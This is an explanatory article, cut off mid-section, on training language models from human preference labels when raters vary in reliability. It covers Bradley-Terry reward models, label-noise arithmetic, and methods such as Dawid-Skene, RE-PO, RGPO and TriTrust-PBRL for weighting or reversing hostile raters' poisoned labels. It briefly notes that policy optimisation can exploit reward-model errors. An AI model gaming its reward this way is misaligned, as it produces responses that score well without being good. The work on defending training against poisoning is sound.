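# Learning preferences from raters of unequal quality: how reliability weighting and ensembles handle noisy and poisoned labels

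## How preference labels train a model, and how raters differ

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments. A developer shows people a prompt with two responses, asks which is better, and adjusts the model to give more of the kind they prefer. The raters are the people who make these judgments and the language models that sometimes stand in for them. They differ in skill and care, and a few may want the finished model to misbehave.

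A rater's reliability is the probability that their label matches the preference the model is meant to learn. Reliability weighting gives more influence to labels from raters with higher estimated reliability. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, each trained on a different sample of the labels, so that a small batch of bad labels does less damage. How much either method can help depends on how a single label affects a model during training and on what kind of mistakes raters make.

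### From a comparison to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), divides the standard process into three stages. The developer first fine-tunes a pretrained language model on good example answers, then collects comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response the rater preferred. In an example from the survey, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether the rater knew the right name, liked the caution, or simply liked the length.

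The comparisons train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score r. In practice it is usually a language model whose output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin of the comparison, and under this model it equals the log-odds of preferring A. A margin of 0 means an even split, a margin of 1 means A is preferred 73% of the time, and a margin of 2.2 means 90%. Adding ten points to every score does not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

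Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. With n comparisons, each with a winner w and a loser l, it minimises the log-loss:

Loss = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The factor 1/n gives every comparison the same weight, regardless of who supplied the label. A label from a specialist who spent ten minutes checking a proof counts as much as one from a rater who clicked the left-hand button for every comparison.

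Labels with equal weight can still affect the reward model by different amounts. Each label pushes the margin in its own direction with a force, given by the slope of the log-loss, of one minus the probability that the current reward model assigns to that label. Suppose the reward model already prefers A by a margin of 2.2. Another label for A pushes with a force of 0.1, and a label for B pushes back with a force of 0.9. A wrong label on an easy comparison like this one therefore pushes nine times as hard as a right one, so a modest number of bad labels can matter.

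In the last stage, the developer trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of high-scoring responses, while a penalty of strength τ keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model it started from. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the reward model's score for that response. Errors in the reward model therefore directly affect the policy. Liu and colleagues point out that the optimisation can exploit these errors and produce responses that score well without being good.

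Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to write each margin as a function of the policy's own probabilities, then minimises the same log-loss directly over the policy. It also gives every comparison equal weight, regardless of who labelled it.

### Four kinds of rater

An accurate rater carefully applies the standard the developer wants, but still errs occasionally when two responses are close. A careless rater answers some or all comparisons without really judging them. A biased rater may be careful but applies the wrong standard. A hostile rater deliberately chooses labels to change what the trained model does, and these labels are called poisoned.

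Careless raters mostly make random errors, which do not depend on the content of the responses or on other raters' errors. Biased raters make systematic errors, which recur for a reason and which many raters may share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common sources of systematic error, including verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where raters prefer an answer that is fluent but wrong. It also lists drift, a change in a rater's labels over time. A rater who was accurate in the morning may be careless by evening, so the four kinds describe behaviour better than they describe people.

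Two numbers capture much of this variety. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, describe a rater by deliberateness, β, and knowledgeability, λ. In their model the true reward is a set of weights θ on features of a response. The rater has a private version of those weights, ϑ, which comes from a normal distribution centred on θ with standard deviation 1/λ. The rater then chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with the private margin multiplied by β:

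P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r_ϑ(A) − r_ϑ(B)))

Deliberateness, β, measures how consistently a rater's choices follow their own view. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either response, and at large β they almost always pick the one they score higher. Knowledgeability, λ, measures how close the rater's view is to the truth, with the rater's ϑ approaching the true θ as λ grows.

An accurate rater has a high β and a high λ. A careless rater has a β near zero, and then λ hardly matters. A biased rater has a high β and a low λ, and a higher β makes this rater's labels worse. Suppose response A is correct and short, response B is wrong and long, and the true reward prefers A by 1. A rater who cares too much about length might prefer B by 0.5. With β = 1, this rater still picks A 38% of the time because their choices are inconsistent. With β = 6, they pick A only 5% of the time.

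The description has limits. It draws each rater's errors of view at random around the truth. If these draws were independent, the errors would tend to cancel across a large crowd, but a taste that most raters share does not cancel, and reliability weighting has the most trouble with this case. Using one β per rater is also crude because, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey, the same person may be highly reliable on some types of prompt and much less so on others.

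Hostile raters do not fit this model, because β cannot fall below zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) uses a similar multiplier on the margin but lets it take any sign. A positive value describes a rater who tends to pick the better response, and a value of zero or below describes non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. This can represent a rater who inverts every judgment, but not an attacker who labels honestly on almost every topic and lies about one.

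### What random error does to a preference

Take a comparison in which the true probability of preferring A is 0.90, and suppose that 20% of labels flip at random. A label for A now arises in two ways, as a true A that survived or as a true B that flipped:

0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

The log-odds fall from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. A still wins most comparisons, but a reward model fitted to these labels learns less than half the true margin.

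Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get the same arithmetic by modeling how attentive each rater is. They study ordinary chatbot users who occasionally see two responses and click on one. These users know best what they were asking for, but nobody checks their clicks. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1, and write the chance of a label for A as 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2), where p is the true probability. A user with η = 0.6 in effect judges 60% of the time and tosses a coin the other 40%. Half of the tosses match the user's judgment by chance, so 20% of the labels are flipped. With p = 0.9, the chance of a label for A is again 0.74.

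The same calculation for other flip rates, always starting from 0.90:

| Labels flipped | Observed probability of A | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 |

If random errors flip fewer than 50% of the labels, a model trained with enough data still learns the correct order of A and B, but the margin between them shrinks. When clean labels favor A 90% of the time, a majority vote of three independent raters picks A 97% of the time, and flipping 20% of the labels lowers this to 83%. The smaller margin also changes the policy less. At a penalty strength of τ = 1, the true margin would multiply the policy's odds of A against B by 9, while the shrunken margin multiplies them by 2.8.

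The shrinkage is also uneven. With 20% of labels flipped, no observed probability can exceed 0.80, so no observed log-odds can exceed 1.39, however strong the true preference. Suppose A beats B by 2.2 in log-odds and B beats C by 2.2, so Bradley-Terry puts A ahead of C by 4.4. After flipping, the two smaller gaps shrink to 1.05 each and the larger one to 1.34, but consistent scores would need the larger gap to be about 2.1. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits such labels exactly. If careless raters cluster on one kind of prompt, the reward model will also understate preferences there relative to other prompts.

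Easy comparisons also separate unsure raters from inattentive ones, who can look alike on hard comparisons. At a true margin of 2.2, an unsure rater with β of about 0.48 picks A 74% of the time, and so does an inattentive rater whose labels flip at 20%. At a margin of 4, the unsure rater picks A 87% of the time, but the inattentive rater picks it only 79% of the time because their labels still flip at the same rate.

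When more than 50% of labels are wrong, the reward model learns to prefer the worse response. Carelessness alone cannot cause this, since random guessing is wrong only half the time on average. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human preferences with the built-in reward in two simulated control tasks from the Adroit suite, and finds contradictions in 60% of comparisons for one dataset and 55% for the other. Rates this high suggest a systematic cause. The raters may have judged the movements by a different standard from the programmed one, in which case the paper's term "noise" is a little misleading. When the researchers artificially flipped labels in another set of tasks, all the methods they tested performed worse as the flip rate neared 50%.

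### How unreliable real preference data are

Text data have no built-in reward to check labels against, so every estimate of label error depends on the standard chosen. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a public test of reward models. They scored both responses in each comparison in Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, with all eight models and counted how many agreed with the human label.

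All eight committee members agreed with 37.07% of the labels, four to seven agreed with 37.16%, one to three with 18.66%, and none with 7.11%. Full agreement was less common for harmlessness labels (22.29%) than for helpfulness labels (42.40%). One label that no member supported concerned Christmas presents for a dog. The rater had chosen a response that proposed asking the dog and rejected one that suggested a dog bed and toys.

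To explain the disagreements, the researchers drew 40 comparisons from each of the four agreement groups and gave each comparison to three new raters. These raters could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", and they had to explain their choices. From the 480 judgments, the researchers identified six sources of unreliability. The table shows each source's share of three sets of problem cases: those where no committee member agreed with the original label and most of the new raters also opposed it, those where most of the new raters found both responses bad, and those from groups where agreement among the new raters was low.

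| Source of unreliability | No committee support | Both responses bad | Low agreement among new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

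More than a quarter of the labels had low or no support from the committee. People usually quote this figure, but it measures disagreement with the committee, not error. Plain mistakes were the main cause only among labels with no support, which made up 7.11% of the dataset. About 64% of those were mistakes, or under 5% of all labels. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from raters who disagreed in good faith or had to choose between two bad answers. These estimates rest on small samples, and Yeh and colleagues concede that the committee itself may depart from true human preferences. Its eight reward models could also share biases if their training data was similar, which would make their unanimous agreement weaker evidence that a label is wrong.

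Other measures give different numbers for the same data. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a software library that flags probable label errors, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.44% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.58% of HelpSteer, 6.09% of UltraFeedback, 38.97% of HH-RLHF (another name for Anthropic-HH) and 47.77% of SHP, which draws on online forums. Nobody checked the flagged items by hand, so these are estimates of how badly the labels fit a pattern. Part of the spread may come from the method, which uses labels on single responses, so a decent answer that lost to a better one can look like an error. For Anthropic-HH, the share of suspect labels is 7%, 26% or 39%, depending on whether "suspect" means no support from the committee, little or no support, or a flag from Cleanlab.

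Another approach compares raters with themselves instead of with an outside standard. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for near-duplicate items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on conversations with many language models, the two scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 pairs (19.91%). In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, they did so in 240 of 673 pairs (35.66%). One rater scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

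Raters in PluriHarms scored prompts for harm rather than comparing responses, and choosing between two concrete responses may be easier to do consistently. Still, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, whereas random errors would be expected to average out. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer cannot use those traits to screen for it when hiring. They leave open whether filtering on consistency gives a better reward model.

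Self-consistency mainly provides information about β. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" when the developer meant "informative" will pass every repeat test, so these tests won't reveal λ.

Agreement between raters is the remaining measure, and it varies with how much data the curators have discarded. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% of examples in HelpSteer2. By contrast, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for over 40,000 samples from more than 6,400 raters. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large gaps more than small ones. Before computing it, the team kept only the three labels per sample that agreed best, and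 discarded samples on which even those three lay far apart. The 0.890 therefore measures agreement after filtering, and Wang and colleagues credit the filtering for part of it. It gives little indication of how often two randomly chosen raters would agree.

### Which datasets record who gave each label

Every rater-level method needs a record of which labels came from the same person. Much public data lacks this. Each example in Anthropic-HH consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and *MixDPO* (2026) notes that the dataset has no subgroup or demographic information about its raters.

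PRISM is the main exception, because its labels can be traced to individual raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 raters from 75 countries, and a sample record in *Drift* (2025) shows a user identifier alongside age, education and other details. But each user contributed at most 50 instances, too few to estimate reliability precisely. Even if the right answers to all 50 were known and a rater got 80% of them right, the 95% confidence interval for their true reliability would be about 69% to 91%. PluriHarms labels can also be traced to raters, but they are ratings of single prompts, not comparisons.

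Some newer datasets include more of the information needed to estimate rater reliability. HelpSteer2 originally included only the mean of the raters' scores for each sample. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues for releasing unaggregated labels, notes that a later update added the individual scores. These show how much raters disagree on a sample, but developers also need a consistent identifier for each rater to track that person across samples. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries, with a median of 67 per person. Its makers promised that nobody could trace the data back to an individual. A random code for each rater would keep that promise and still let developers estimate reliability, because the methods only need to know which labels came from the same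 person.

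## Estimating how reliable each rater is

A developer who knows which labels came from the same person can estimate that person's reliability by using test questions, by measuring agreement with other raters, or by working out the correct labels and the raters' reliabilities together. Most current methods use the last approach because it needs no answer key.

### Test questions and agreement

The most direct method is to hide test questions in a rater's ordinary work. The developer picks comparisons where one response is clearly better and counts how often the rater chooses it. Because the answers follow the developer's standard, this exposes biased raters as well as careless ones. But test questions use paid rating time without giving the model new training data, and a few dozen of them give only a rough estimate. A good score on clear cases is also weak evidence that the rater judges close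 ones well.

Raters' reliability can be estimated from how often they agree with other raters. This doesn't require known answers, but several people must label the same comparison. It tends to understate a good rater's reliability, because the others make mistakes too. If two raters choose the correct label with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and err independently, they agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). So a rater who is right 90% of the time would agree with one who is right 70% of the time on only 66% of comparisons, on average.

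### The Dawid-Skene procedure

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a procedure in 1979 that allows for the other raters' mistakes. It has four steps:

1. Guess the correct label for every comparison, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often their labels match the guesses.
3. Update the guesses. Each label now gets a probability of being correct, and raters with higher scores count for more.
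4. Score the raters again against these probabilities, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

Suppose rater 1 has a true reliability of 0.90 and raters 2 and 3 have 0.70 each. They err independently, and all three label the same 100 comparisons. On average, all three agree on 45 comparisons, rater 1 disagrees with both of the others on 13, and raters 2 and 3 each disagree with both of the others on 21.

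Rater 1 agrees with the majority on 87 of the 100 comparisons, and raters 2 and 3 agree with it on 79 each. Their first reliability scores are therefore 0.87, 0.79 and 0.79, which puts rater 1 only 8 points ahead of the others when the true gap is 20.

In step 3, each vote multiplies the odds of the label the rater chose by p/(1 − p), where p is the rater's score. This factor is 0.87/0.13 = 6.69 for rater 1 and 0.79/0.21 = 3.76 for each of the others. If both responses start out equally likely to be better, then when rater 1 disagrees with the other two, the odds that the majority is right are 3.76 × 3.76 / 6.69 = 2.11, or a probability of 68%. The same calculation gives 99% when all three raters agree and 87% when rater 2 or rater 3 disagrees with the other two.

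Step 4 adds up the probabilities that rater 1's labels are correct:

45 × 0.99 + 13 × 0.32 + 42 × 0.87 ≈ 85

Rater 1's score becomes 0.85, and the other two fall to 0.74. Further rounds widen the gap:

| | First scores | After one round | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of rater 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Reliability of raters 2 and 3 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Probability, from these scores, that the majority is right when rater 1 stands alone | 68% | 59% | 38% |

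At the seventh update of the labels, the probability in the last row drops below 50%, and the procedure's label there now matches rater 1's instead of the other two raters'. The final labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87% for majority voting.

Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximisation, or EM. Each round's estimated reliabilities make the observed labels at least as probable as the previous round's did, but the process can settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

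### Crowd-BT and the step to comparisons

Dawid-Skene treats every comparison as a separate question, so a label on A against B has no bearing on B against C. Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues published in 2013, connects them by giving each response a Bradley-Terry score. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, write its formula for rater k in this form:

P(k prefers A to B) = q × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) × σ(r(B) − r(A))

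Here q is the probability that the rater reports the preference that follows from the scores, and 1 − q is the probability that they report the opposite. A q of 0.8 has the same effect as flipping 20% of labels at random. A rater with q = 0.5 adds no information, and one with q = 0 always reports the opposite.

Crowd-BT estimates the scores and every rater's q together. If only one rater has compared A with C, other raters' comparisons of A with B and B with C still provide a check on that rater. But Crowd-BT learns a separate score for each item in a fixed collection, and many responses in a language model's training data appear in only one or two comparisons. Current methods replace the list of scores with a model that can score any response.

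### Using the model in training as the reference

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, check each label against the language model they are training. Each rater has a reliability η, and each label has a weight w, the probability that it is correct. If the current model gives the label a probability p, then:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

RE-PO trains the model as if each label were correct with probability w and reversed with probability 1 − w. It then moves the rater's estimated reliability, η, toward the average w of their labels. In the main experiments, η starts at 0.9 and moves 10% of the way toward that average with each small batch of data.

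For a rater with η = 0.8, a label to which the model assigns probability p = 0.9 gets w = 0.97, and one with p = 0.1 gets w = 0.31. In ordinary training, the unexpected label's gradient on the margin would be nine times as large as the expected one's. Under RE-PO, the gradient's size is w − p, which is 0.21 for the unexpected label and 0.07 for the expected one, so it is only about three times as large.

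Cao and colleagues write that when w is close to zero, training moves toward the opposite response. For DPO with freshly computed weights, this happens only for raters with η below 0.5. When η is above 0.5, w is always larger than p, so training still moves toward the response the rater chose, but more weakly.

The largest reported gain from RE-PO came from adding it to DPO on Mistral-7B, a small open model, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. This benchmark uses a language model to judge how often a model's answers beat reference answers, and corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. But the training data did not identify raters, so the researchers treated every label as coming from one virtual rater. The result therefore supports weighting individual labels but does not test rater-level reliability.

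The gain also depended on the starting value of η. Values of 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9% and 31.4%. The main experiments used 0.9, which scored best on this same benchmark, so some of the seven-point gain may come from tuning. In two of the eight combinations of base model and training loss, RE-PO had a lower length-controlled win rate than label smoothing, a simpler method that assumes the same small error rate for every label.

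Cao and colleagues tested the reliability estimates in a separate experiment. They treated GPT-4o's labels as correct and added increasing amounts of artificial noise to copies of UltraFeedback, each representing one rater. The estimates closely followed the true reliabilities. With two simulated raters, the estimate for the clean one stayed steady while the estimate for the noisy one fell.

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan's *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (2025) also works with individual labels. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates the reliability of each judgment and uses that estimate to weight reward-model training.

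### Confusion matrices and raters with few labels

A single reliability score doesn't show what kind of mistakes a rater makes. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, return to the fuller version of Dawid-Skene, which gives each rater a confusion matrix. In their method, RGPO, the matrix has three rows for the true state (A is better, the two tie, or B is better) and three columns for the rater's label. Each cell holds the probability of that label given that true state. A rater who avoids choosing between the responses has high values in the tie column, and one who always picks the left-hand response has high values in that response's column, whichever response is better.

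RGPO fits these matrices with the Dawid-Skene rounds and averages each matrix's diagonal to get one score per rater. A rater who guesses evenly among the three labels scores 0.33, and one who never answers "tie" cannot score above 0.67, even if they pick the better response whenever there is one. RGPO then drops comparisons it classifies as ties and gives more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

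Both RE-PO and RGPO have results on MultiPref, with its 227 identified raters. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Base model | DPO alone | DPO with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| RE-PO | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| RGPO | Llama-3-8B | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% | 52.0% |

The two teams trained their models differently, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. RE-PO's gains held up under a different judge model. RGPO's gains were less consistent, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 78.2% with DPO alone to 77.1% with RGPO. Neither team added noise to the labels in these experiments, so the results show how well the methods handle ordinary disagreement between raters. The amount of true error in the labels is unknown.

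It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowing who the raters are. RE-PO's comparison with plain DPO does not separate the effect of rater identities from the effect of weighting labels. When Huang and colleagues removed the reliability-estimation step from RGPO on Llama-3-8B, the win rate fell to 35.8%, about the same as plain DPO. But that step also removes comparisons it classes as ties, which made up 29% of MultiPref, compared with 12% under an unweighted vote. When the team instead dropped labels in which raters had reported low confidence, the win rate was 36.1%, but this removed only 4% of labels. Discarding more of the ambiguous comparisons might have worked as well as estimating reliability.

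The two methods also score the same raters differently. RE-PO gives most MultiPref raters a reliability close to 1, with a tail of much lower values, while RGPO's scores average 0.646. Part of the gap comes from how the methods treat ties. Another part probably arises because RE-PO allows for some disagreement on close comparisons and does not count all of it as error. A cut-off such as "drop everyone below 0.7" would therefore have very different effects under the two methods.

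RGPO's second dataset, HelpSteer2, has no rater identifiers, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list instead. They treated all the first labels as one rater's, all the second labels as another's, and so on. They found consistent differences between positions, and win rates mostly improved, but each position's score may combine labels from many people.

Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, and the team traced this mainly to people who had labelled very few comparisons. A standard remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain individual estimate toward the group average:

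shrunken estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of true reliability across raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose reliabilities average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a rater gets 5 of 10 test questions right. V is about 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, which gives ω = 0.38 and a shrunken estimate of 0.68. If the rater instead got 50 of 100 right, the estimate would be 0.54.

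*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies this formula to a related problem. When people rate responses from 0 to 100, some use the whole scale and others stay near the top. PEBS fits a slope and an offset for each rater to convert the reward model's scores into that person's ratings, then shrinks both toward the group. On 1,394 raters from PRISM, it reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points with one shared conversion to 23.3. Separate conversions without shrinkage achieved 23.7, so most of the gain came from treating raters individually. Shrinkage mattered most for raters with little data. With it, individual conversions beat the shared one once each person had 5 ratings, compared with 20 without it.

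However, PEBS does not identify which raters are wrong. As long as the slope is positive, rescaling a rater's scores preserves the order of any two responses, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without the rescaling. On MultiPref, where the labels are ordered preferences instead of numerical ratings, the error fell by only 0.47%. Shrinkage also disadvantages unusual raters. Raj reports that predictions got worse for 28% of raters, and warns that the method shrinks estimates most for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from under-represented groups.

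### Reversing a consistently wrong rater

A rater who is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided the developer knows to reverse their labels. TriTrust-PBRL, the method that Hosseini and colleagues propose, does this with a trust value α for each rater:

P(k prefers A to B) = σ(α × (r(A) − r(B)))

As in the rater model of Liu, Lu and Sun, the multiplier α can be positive, negative or zero. A negative α turns a label for A into evidence for B, and an α of zero gives the label no effect on the reward model. Training adjusts α and the reward model together. A rater's α rises when their labels tend to agree with the current margins and falls when they tend to disagree. For a rater who guesses at random, the average update moves α back toward zero. The method divides every α by the largest absolute value among them, which keeps them all between −1 and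 1.

The risk is that the whole system settles the wrong way round, with honest raters at −1, hostile ones at 1 and a reward model that prefers worse responses. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with four raters, where hostile raters applied the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction across 200 runs:

| Raters | Reward model starts at zero | Reward model starts with large random margins |
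|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

When the reward margins start at zero, the first update counts all raters equally, so the larger group, reliable or hostile, sets the direction. Large random starting margins already favor a direction before any labels are used, and training tends to keep it. With ten raters, the zero start found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones. Results were near chance when the two groups were equal, and the learned reward was reversed when hostile raters were in the majority. Random raters had little effect on this threshold.

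The researchers then trained simulated robots on comparisons of their movements, with one hostile rater among four. On Sweep-Into, a task of pushing an object into a hole, TriTrust-PBRL reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, which gives every rater equal weight, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons, reached about half TriTrust-PBRL's rate. On Cheetah-Run, a running task, TriTrust-PBRL scored about 800, while PEBBLE and RIME scored at most 570. RIME was not designed for raters who reverse all their preferences, so the comparison favours TriTrust-PBRL.

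A hostile rater could be more useful than a random one. On Walker-Walk, a walking task, the team compared two groups of five raters, each with two reliable raters. The reward after 500 comparisons was 263 when the other three raters were random, and 533 when one of those three was replaced with a hostile rater. The same kind of swap helped with few comparisons in three of the four pairs of groups tested, but the difference had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

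Crowd-BT's formula can in principle reverse a rater's labels too, by setting q near zero. On Walker-Walk, with two reliable raters, two random raters and one hostile rater, a version with that formula learned more slowly than the full method and levelled off around 850, compared with 950 for the full method.

All these raters were simulated, and the hostile ones reversed the true preference on every comparison. When a rater reversed it on only a quarter or half of comparisons, the learned trust ended mildly positive or near zero, so the method reduced that rater's influence without reversing the labels. None of the experiments used language data.

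### What makes reliability identifiable

Reliability is identifiable when the labels, given enough of them, allow only one set of values. Agreement rates show what this requires. Define a rater's edge as a = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater, 0 for a random one and −1 for one who is always wrong. Let c₁₂ be twice the agreement rate of raters 1 and 2, minus one. If their errors are independent given the true answer, c₁₂ = a₁a₂. With three raters, this gives:

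a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

In the earlier example, rater 1 agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and raters 2 and 3 agree with each other 58% of the time. That gives a₁² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64. We can therefore estimate, without knowing any correct answers, that rater 1 has an edge of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.90.

The calculation requires every pair of raters to have comparisons in common. Models with trust values also need overlap between raters. If rater 1 labels only cooking prompts and rater 2 only legal ones, doubling rater 1's α and halving every cooking margin leaves all the predictions unchanged. One shared comparison with a clear margin fixes the ratio of their α values, which equals the ratio of their log-odds on that comparison. Hosseini and colleagues prove that a chain of such overlaps, together with a chain of comparisons linking all the responses, determines the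 rewards and trust values up to a common scale, a sign and a constant added to every reward.

In language data, a comparison normally pairs two responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links one prompt to another. The proof's argument still determines the margins within each prompt, and training on comparisons uses only those margins. The argument also still requires different raters to judge some of the same pairs. In the robot experiments, no two raters judged the same pair, and only the shared reward model connected their labels. That worked in practice, but the proof does not cover it.

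Even with overlap, the estimates need a lot of labels. With 100 comparisons, the 58% agreement between raters 2 and 3 has a standard error of about 5 points. An error of that size can put the estimate of a₁² anywhere between 0.39 and 1.7, even though a₁² cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 comparisons, the same calculation puts rater 1's reliability between 0.89 and 0.91. More raters also help, because each one adds agreement rates to check the estimates against.

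A label reveals more about a rater's reliability when the true preference is further from an even split. A label on an even split reveals nothing about the rater, so the convergence proof in Cao and colleagues assumes that each rater sees at least one comparison where the true preference is not evenly split. Their formulas show that, for a rater whose reliability is near 0.5, a label on a 90 to 10 split carries 16 times as much information about the rater as one on a 60 to 40 split.

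The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true label. If raters 2 and 3 share some mistakes and agree 70% of the time instead of 58%, the estimated reliability of rater 1 falls from 0.90 to 0.75 and the estimates for the other two rise from 0.70 to 0.82, although no rater's true reliability has changed.

The last requirement concerns the sign of the edge, because the formula gives a₁² and the edge could be 0.8 or −0.8. Reliabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70 fit the labels as well as 0.10, 0.30 and 0.30 with every true answer reversed. Crowd-BT has the same symmetry, because replacing q with 1 − q and changing the sign of every margin only swaps the two terms of its formula. So does TriTrust-PBRL, because (−α) × (−margin) = α × margin. Collecting more labels from the same raters therefore doesn't help distinguish "all honest" from "all reversed".

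Something outside the labels has to break this tie. Dawid-Skene usually starts from a majority vote, and TriTrust-PBRL starts from equal trust and zero margins. Both assume that better-than-chance raters have most of the influence on the first update. In Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic tests, every rater supplied the same number of labels, so counting raters was enough to check this assumption. When some raters supply more labels than others, they have more influence on the first update, so a few hostile accounts with many labels could outvote a larger group of honest people.

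RE-PO relies on its starting model instead. Cao and colleagues prove that its reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, but only if the model already matches the true preferences perfectly. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to give high confidence to wrong labels. RE-PO would also lower its reliability estimates for raters whose labels disagreed with the model, including those who were right.

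Test questions with known answers can show which of the two mirror-image solutions is right without relying on the majority or the model. A handful can be enough, because there are only two solutions to choose between. If rater 1's reliability is either 0.90 or 0.10, each correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 0.90 by nine, so three correct answers in a row multiply them by 729.

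## Resampling preferences by rater reliability

A developer who has a reliability score for every rater still has to decide how the scores should affect each rater's influence on the trained model. One way is to resample the training comparisons so that labels from reliable raters appear more often, fit a model to the resampled data, and repeat. This adapts the bootstrap, which statisticians developed to measure uncertainty and which does not correct for bad raters in its original form.

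### The bootstrap and its weighted version

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to estimate how much a fitted model would change if the data had come out differently. The developer draws n comparisons at random from the original n, putting each one back before the next draw. The resulting sample, called a bootstrap replicate, includes some comparisons several times and leaves out about 37% of them. The developer fits a model to this replicate, then repeats the process with new draws. If a margin varies a lot between the fitted models, the data don't determine it well.

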